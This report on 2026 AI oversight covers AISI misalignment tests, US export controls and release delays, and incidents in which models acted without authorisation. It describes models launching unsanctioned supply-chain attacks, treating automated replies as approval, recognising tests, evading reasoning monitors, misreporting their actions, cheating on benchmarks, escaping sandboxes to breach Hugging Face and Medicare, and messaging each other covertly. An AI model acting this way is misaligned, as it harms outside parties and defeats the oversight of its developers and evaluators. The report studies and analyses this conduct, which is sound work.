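The incident fell short of a full loss of control. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems. But AISI could shut the agents down only once someone noticed the misbehaviour, which had begun three days earlier, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

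### What AISI changed

In August, AISI said that staff would have to justify giving a cyber test internet access, which had been the default. It also promised live monitoring that could block forbidden actions, and extra checks that agents could solve each task by the intended route. By then it had scanned about 40,000 records of past tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

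AISI has changed at least some of its practice. When it published new hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in December, it said it had run all of them without internet access (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). However, a setup error had given the models more access to the simulated network than AISI intended. Even careful testers evidently still make setup errors, so a safe test needs barriers that work when part of the setup is wrong.

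Cutting off internet access also removes the conditions that exposed the misbehaviour in July. AISI now has to study this behaviour in simulations, which are safer but less realistic.

### The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test based on the July incident and similar incidents at the developers. The test placed OpenAI's models in simulated hacking exercises. In each exercise, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The instructions specified which systems the model could attack. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, generated the response to every action the tested model took, so nothing reached a real system.

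The team wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, for up to 200 turns a run. GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack on an outside target in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The GPT-5.5 result came from fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still working towards an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

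The team then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and added one sentence saying that anything not listed was off limits. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A developer could make the same change to its own instructions with almost no effort, but an 8 per cent failure rate would still be far too high for an agent with real internet access.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have said no, so the test may overstate how often Astra would attack under close supervision. But companies often use agents so that nobody has to supervise each step.

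AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off, and Souly and colleagues think those safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The results therefore show the model's own tendencies, not the risk that OpenAI's product poses to the public.

### Comparing eight models

In October, AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported results from the same type of test for eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

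| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Off limits or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Off limits or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Off limits or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Off limits or harmful |
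| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Off limits or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models attempted an attack at least once, so what happened in July is unlikely to have been a fluke. A score of zero also needs interpreting, because models can hold back for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into practical obstacles, or expected to, so a more skilful model with the same attitude might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was off limits or harmful, which is far more reassuring if its reasoning was sincere.

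The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model reasoned at such length that it ran out of memory before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

### Knowing better and attacking anyway

Järviniemi and colleagues also simulated the July incident. They took the summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue from there. Even with 16 such additions, it carried on with the attack in every run. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

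Yet when the researchers stopped and asked Mythos 5 about the situation, it usually said, correctly, that continuing would harm a real person. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said the same. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Still, testers can't rely on asking a model how it would behave.

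In Anthropic's separate analysis, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The two organisations worked closely together and studied the same incident, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate investigations.

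Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it finish its task. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when the models used false reasoning to do so, but their evidence is indirect because AISI doesn't know in detail how Anthropic trained the model.

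This kind of reasoning also makes a model harder to monitor. Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's incident, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable.

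### When the model recognises the test

AISI distinguishes simulation awareness, when a model suspects that its surroundings are simulated, from evaluation awareness, when it suspects that testers want to see whether it behaves. Simulation awareness may make a model seem worse than it is, because it may do things in a simulation that it wouldn't do to real people, while evaluation awareness may make it seem better, because it may behave better than it otherwise would.

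AISI checks for evaluation awareness by searching the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, and by asking the model after the run what the test was for. In the supply-chain test, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but identified that purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked. The higher figure probably overstates how often the model was suspicious while working, since the question itself may prompt the suspicion, but 2 per cent may be too low because a model needn't write down every suspicion. In the sabotage study, all four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from records of real use when asked to.

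The attack rate fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for the later Anthropic models, but the later models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. The drop could mean that Anthropic has made its models better behaved, or that the models have become better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell which.

GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. In 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. It was often right, so it may have attacked some targets that it didn't believe were real. But Souly and colleagues found that it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also invented evidence of fabrication, in one case by miscounting the characters in a string.

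Misbehaviour is still concerning when a model believes it is in a simulation, because that belief can be wrong. In July, Mythos 5 described its real targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal use of models, even though that work was real. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model says its environment is not real.

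All these checks depend heavily on what models write in their reasoning. Astra's reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models that AISI's tools sometimes missed its statements about being in a simulation. OpenAI has found that models in the Astra class can evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, at least when testers instruct them to. If models stopped writing down their suspicions that they were being tested, AISI would lose its main way of telling whether they were only pretending to behave well.

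### What 300 clean runs can show

Claude Opus 5.5 attempted no attack in 300 runs. If the runs are independent, this rules out only attack rates above roughly 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For a model that attacks at a rate p, the chance of seeing no attack in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1 per cent and 300 runs, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. When a test records no attacks, dividing three by the number of runs gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at the same confidence level.

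A company that gave 10,000 similar tasks to a model with an attack rate of 1 per cent could expect about 100 attacks. To lower the upper limit on that rate to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an attack.

The limit of 1 per cent is also optimistic, because the 300 runs consisted of three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If the model did the same thing in all three attempts at each scenario, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the limit would be about 3 per cent. Evaluation awareness could weaken the result much more. If the model recognised the test in 270 runs and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 would show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and the limit would be almost 10 per cent.

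These limits apply only to the situations that the test covers. A model could pass every hacking scenario and still misbehave when it manages a company's accounts.

Searching existing records can cover far more cases than a new test, since no government tester could run a simulation millions of times. Anthropic used a model to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about, all from cybersecurity evaluations, and no others as serious.

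### What other public bodies publish

Among the public bodies described so far, AISI has published the most complete record of misalignment tests. The nearest equivalent is probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing for deception. CAISI may run similar tests, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

The EU's AI Office had announced no formal evaluation of any model by early December. The international network's joint exercises were not designed to measure whether a model acts on its own, against its instructions.

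Governments therefore rely heavily on one institute to learn about misalignment, and other laboratories can't easily repeat its work on closed models. Anthropic and AISI have given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to review the July incident. That review is a useful check on one incident, but it doesn't replace having a second agency run its own tests.

### Should these results guide a release?

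The best argument for using these results in release decisions is that a bad result is hard to dismiss. Astra ignored the limits of its task in almost a third of runs, which was a failure to follow instructions whether or not it believed its targets were real. AISI obtained its results before the public release, early enough to inform the decision. The comparison with Sol is also more reliable than either model's rate alone, as it would be in a capability test.

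A finding like this could justify measures short of a ban, such as requiring filters that customers can't switch off, human approval for certain actions, or a delay while the developer trains the model further. Modest precautions like these need less evidence than a ban does.

Critics can reply that the tests cover too little. AISI built the supply-chain test after models had already attacked real targets, so it was testing for a known problem. Nothing in AISI's clean record from December 2025 pointed to the events of July. The institute called spotting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question", Help Net Security reported.

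OpenAI, however, says its own alignment tests show that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be true if Astra follows the rules better in most work but worse in difficult hacking exercises. A government that relied on either set of results alone would be misled. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

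The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control. A short review before Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally did not reveal the model's most concerning behaviour, which the company saw only later, during monitored internal use. The institute therefore favours releasing models in stages, with live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

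Making a pass compulsory would also give developers a strong reason to train their models on scenarios like AISI's. A model that had merely learnt to recognise such scenarios would pass too, so a regulator could end up approving the models that are best at recognising tests.

Most of these objections are much stronger against trusting a good result than against acting on a bad one. It is reasonable to impose precautions on a model that attacks outsiders in 30 per cent of simulated runs, even if it would do so far less often in ordinary work, but it would be a mistake to waive them because a model attacked nobody in 300 runs. Bad results can still mislead, as Astra's frequent and often correct suspicions show, so the developer should be allowed to repeat the test in a more convincing setting.

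### What would settle it

The most useful next step would be to find out why the newer Anthropic models do so well. AISI could build scenarios that these models don't recognise as tests, or compare runs in which they voice suspicion with runs in which they don't. If Opus 5.5 behaved equally well in many runs without any sign of suspicion, the improvement would probably be real. If attacks reappeared, the low scores would be almost no evidence of safety.

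Testers also need to know whether their scores predict behaviour in real use. A developer could count unsanctioned actions per million agent tasks for each of its models and give AISI the figures. If Mythos 5 were far worse than Opus 5 in comparable work, as it was in the simulations, governments would have good reason to rely on the tests' ranking. AISI can't make this comparison without company records, which it has no power to demand.

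The hardest test would be to predict a failure that nobody has yet seen. As with capabilities, AISI could record its predictions before a release and check them afterwards. So far, its best-known simulations have reproduced a past incident. A few correct predictions, without too many false alarms, would do more to justify a role in release decisions than many more runs of its existing scenarios.

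## Who has actually stopped or delayed a release

In 2026 the US government held back models from two companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic held back others on their own initiative. No testing institute ordered any of these stops, and neither AISI nor CAISI had the power to. The table compares what the main public bodies can do.

| Power | AISI | CAISSI | White House offices and the NSA | Commerce Department, under export law | AI Office, for the European Commission |
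|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a developer to act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Require information | No | No | No | Only to enforce export rules | Yes |
| Test a model | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Through CAISSI | Yes |
| Recommend changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delay a release | No | No | By request only | For foreign users | No approval stage before release |
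| Restrict a model | No | No | By request only | For foreign users | Yes |
| Withdraw a model | No | No | No | Not directly | Yes |
| Fine a developer | No | No | No | For breaking export rules | Yes |

The table leaves out the Energy Department, which would gain powers over developers only if Congress passed S. 2938. In May the administration was considering a mandatory review before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but Executive Order 14409 made the review voluntary. The NSA wants access to every model, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

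The AI Office has the most complete set of powers, but by early December the Commission had not announced any restriction or withdrawal. The US Commerce Department made the most drastic intervention of the year, using export controls.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, a government order barred foreign nationals from using either version. The order also covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according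 to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, but officials told Anthropic they had learnt of a way around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found it, using prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, blocking Fable denied attackers only what they could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it.

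The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer described it as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Wiles and Bessent. CAISI's tests played little part. The government gave no reasons, so observers looked for political ones. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely.

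On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's findings support lifting the order but not imposing it.

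The government also obtained promises in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The agreement therefore gave officials some influence over models Anthropic had not yet released, although the dispute was about one jailbreak.

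### How export law can block a model

The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over exports with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the department privately tell a company, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department fairly regularly uses these letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

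US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of either model, including deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The department's order required a licence that Anthropic didn't have, so Anthropic had to shut out every foreign user. Because it couldn't tell which users were foreign, it had to shut out Americans too.

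The complete withdrawal was thus a side effect that the government can't count on next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. A developer with such controls could keep serving Americans, including criminals, under a similar order.

Export law has other gaps. It gives officials little power over a Chinese company that offers its own model from its own servers, even if the model can do everything that worried them about Fable. It also doesn't require a developer to submit a model for testing or to repair its safeguards, although officials can ask for both in return for lifting an order. And it is poorly suited to dealing with misalignment. If an agent run by American staff in Texas broke into a hospital's network in Ohio without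 being told to, the company might not have exported anything.

It is unclear whether the June order would have survived in court. The power to send private letters mainly concerns weapons of mass destruction, while Fable's alleged weakness concerned hacking. Just Security also called the order's breadth unprecedented. Anthropic objected publicly but settled the matter by negotiation.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

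While Fable was still offline, the White House's offices for cyber security and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

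The request had no legal force, and the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for did not exist yet. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but the government had just forced a rival to take its best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to expect serious consequences if it refused.

On 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 with about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI submitted names and the government responded (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government "picking the customers" (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). Officials could test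 a model thoroughly without deciding which companies get it first.

Officials had been able to preview the model for about a month. A source told Axios that the officials intervened because its abilities were similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI had tested the model and placed it below "Critical", the highest level of danger in the company's Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

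According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The government published no results, so outsiders don't know whether CAISI found a problem or whether OpenAI changed anything. Transformer considered CAISI peripheral to both the delay and the approval. Both accounts can be true if CAISI ran the tests and other officials made the decision.

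OpenAI announced on 7 July that the general release would be on 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). That was 13 days after the preview began, about as long as Altman had hoped. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", but a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law, because the executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A developer planning its next launch could reasonably conclude that it needed approval.

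### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI itself decided to delay its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. As its Preparedness Framework required, it expanded its tests and paused any internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI told the administration about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

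OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating, which means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also attacked a hardened browser so that opening a web file was enough to let it run commands on the computer.

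OpenAI released Astra early that month despite the rating, because it judged that stronger safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, and planned to extend them later to more network defenders. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also relied on separate filters and monitoring because Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of these requests.

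The tests for misalignment are harder to reconcile with the decision. OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks ranked the models the other way round. Both organisations ran their tests without the usual cyber safeguards, so these don't explain the disagreement. It is unclear how much weight OpenAI gave AISI's results.

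On 28 September, however, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond the work it was authorised to do and described its own actions inaccurately, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that nobody had said which ones.

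This is the clearest case in 2026 of misalignment tests stopping a release. No law required the decision, and OpenAI announced it just one day before its annual developer conference. The company continued the series, and in December AISI published tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's framework has an advantage over the government's informal decisions because outsiders can read its definition of Critical and ask whether the company followed it. But a company can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February, according to Axios.

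### Anthropic's pause in November

In the most recent case, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its classifiers for blocking misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Its chief executive announced the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He gave no test scores, did not name the models and set no date for ending the pause.

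Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), though Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, gave that figure as the length of the release delay. The release pause is a separate decision that depends on better classifiers, so it could last less than six weeks or much longer.

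Anthropic had been a listed company for only 11 days when it announced the delay. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading doesn't show what caused the rise, but it is some evidence against the claim that investors will punish any company that slows down. Anthropic would face more pressure if a competitor released a much better model during the pause.

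### Are existing powers enough?

The events of June are the best evidence that the US government can already stop a model. The Commerce Department cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users within hours, and the White House delayed another with a request. The European Commission, which has powers written specifically for AI, has moved much more slowly. Informal decisions also let officials respond to dangers that legislators didn't foresee. Both American interventions ended within three weeks, which limited the harm from any mistake.

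But these interventions show only what one government can do to its own companies. The June order also cut off customers in Britain and the EU, though neither Britain nor the EU could have imposed or lifted it. Even in the US, stopping a model depends on officials wanting to do so. Both interventions were about people misusing a model for hacking. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July without being instructed to, OpenAI itself deactivated one of the models involved, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody knows whether the government would have stepped in if the company had kept using it.

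Critics of the informal approach say that companies can't predict it. Roytburg and Nolan report that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime", and that others objected to the lack of published criteria or any way to appeal. The treatment of OpenAI's models supports the critics. In June the White House held back GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rated below Critical. In September OpenAI released a more capable model that it rated Critical, and no similar request became public.

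There may be a good explanation, such as Astra's stronger safeguards or the federal testing framework that officials finished in the meantime. Outsiders can't check, because the framework is still unpublished. The administration has also declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a non-profit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

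The other complaint is that officials barely use the tests. The Fable case strongly supports this, since CAISI's earlier work had little influence on the order. GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence, because the government did wait for more testing before the general release. A decision that ignores test results may block a model that adds little to what attackers can already do, or allow one that adds a great deal. It may also discourage people from reporting problems. The whole product went offline soon after Amazon's researchers found a weakness, and a company that expects this to happen again may be more reluctant to share such findings.

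Defenders can reply that officials may have had classified evidence and that Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product. Those points could justify keeping some of the reasons secret, but they don't explain why the letter gave Anthropic none of the details it would need to fix any problem.

Written criteria are possible even for something as hard to measure as a jailbreak. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring each one on four questions:

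- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools offer?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question. The proposal is only a draft, written by companies whose own products it would cover, and it doesn't say how high a score would have to be before a government should act. Still, with a standard like this, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could at least have disagreed about a specific number.

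The US government can hold back an American company's model for a few weeks, but it has not shown the public that it uses test results to decide when to do so. Congress could require officials to give reasons, consider the test results and allow an appeal without making delays more common. Anthropic, the company that the June order hurt most, supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. In June Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

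### What to look for in the next case

The administration could clear up much of the disagreement about June by publishing its letter and a summary of what CAISI had found by then. If CAISI had evidence that Amazon's technique gave attackers something they couldn't get from GPT-5.5, the order would look much more reasonable. If its findings matched Anthropic's, a complete ban on foreign users would be hard to defend.

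The most useful evidence from future models would be whether agencies treat similar results similarly. Before meeting a developer, agencies could write down which results would make them ask for a delay. If they kept to this for several models from different companies, informal decisions might be predictable enough. Critics would have a much stronger case for a law if a company on bad terms with the White House waited longer than a rival with the same results.

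No developer has yet openly defied one of these interventions. A refusal or a court challenge would show whether the government has the legal authority to intervene or relies mainly on companies wanting to avoid a conflict.

GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November pause are cases the companies chose to announce. The public doesn't know how many other models failed an internal test and were released anyway. Anthropic now has outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Johnson. Those evaluators could count such releases and publish the number without revealing the tests.

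## Training, internal use, open weights and incidents outside the mandates

Testing before release protects customers and the public from a finished product, but some of the most serious incidents in 2026 involved models that developers were still training or testing. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Government testers usually don't see open-weight models until they are released to everyone.

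### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models for its own use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software store on 12 May, and an agent found a way onto the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July didn't know that the agents had built a message board. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests.

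By 11 July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own tests. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents. The company connected them to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

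Because the main model was for internal use only, rules triggered by a release would not have led a government to test it. The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 ends when outside partners receive a model, and this model was never meant for outside partners. AISI and CAISI test the models that developers offer them. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's duties begin before release. S. 2938 would cover internal models better because its duties begin with a large training run, but it is still only a bill.

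Testing a model before release doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, copying some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 before its general release on 9 July. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for its hacking tests, so the attack is weak evidence about the version customers were using, but it shows that a model can be less safe in its developer's laboratory than in customers' hands.

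The training records would probably have revealed more than a test of the finished model. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sent each other forbidden messages. A tester who receives only the final version can't see that trend or the company's own exercises, which were part of the cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

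### What the authorities knew and what they could do

OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. An unnamed source added that the company had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach, which suggests that contact began on 20 July at the earliest. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026).

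The FBI can investigate computer crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, said that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). But criminal law usually requires a person who meant to break in, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents. The White House and CAISI had no specific power to demand OpenAI's records or halt its tests. The EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents on 2 August and later used it. In July, deactivating the internal model was therefore left to OpenAI.

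The most detailed outside account came from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, but OpenAI limited what they could examine. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that they agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. Mission Local said their account covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gave 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out May, the month when the failure to act most needs explaining, judging by Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and others. California's attorney general has announced his own investigation, which should not have to accept the company's choice of dates.

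### Australia's 84-day wait

On 18 June OpenAI's agents gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that handles claims for Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September. A TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, notes that the notification came 84 days after the breach.

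No AI law required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. California's AI law applies to OpenAI, but it covers only the most serious incidents, and its reports go to a state office. Data breach laws are only a partial substitute, because they typically require the hacked organisation to disclose the breach, and it can't do that if it hasn't noticed the break-in.

A strict deadline would have had a limited effect, because deadlines usually run from discovery. Even if OpenAI discovered the breach on 1 August, 44 of the 84 days had already passed. Under a 15-day limit, the notice on 10 September would have been on time if OpenAI had discovered the breach on or after 26 August. A duty to monitor what agents do during training and testing could have shortened the wait much more.

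The Australian case was one of many. According to the TechRadar article, one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The author counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing that four companies disclosed between July and October, and thinks the real number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. His company sells security products, so he benefits if the problem looks large, but most of his examples come from the developers' own disclosures.

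On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations, including some that run government websites, about its models' activity and was still notifying others. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* reports that newspapers named the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, among those affected. OpenAI generally withholds the names to protect the organisations, which is reasonable but leaves the public dependent on the company's judgement of which incidents were serious.

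### Open-weight and foreign models

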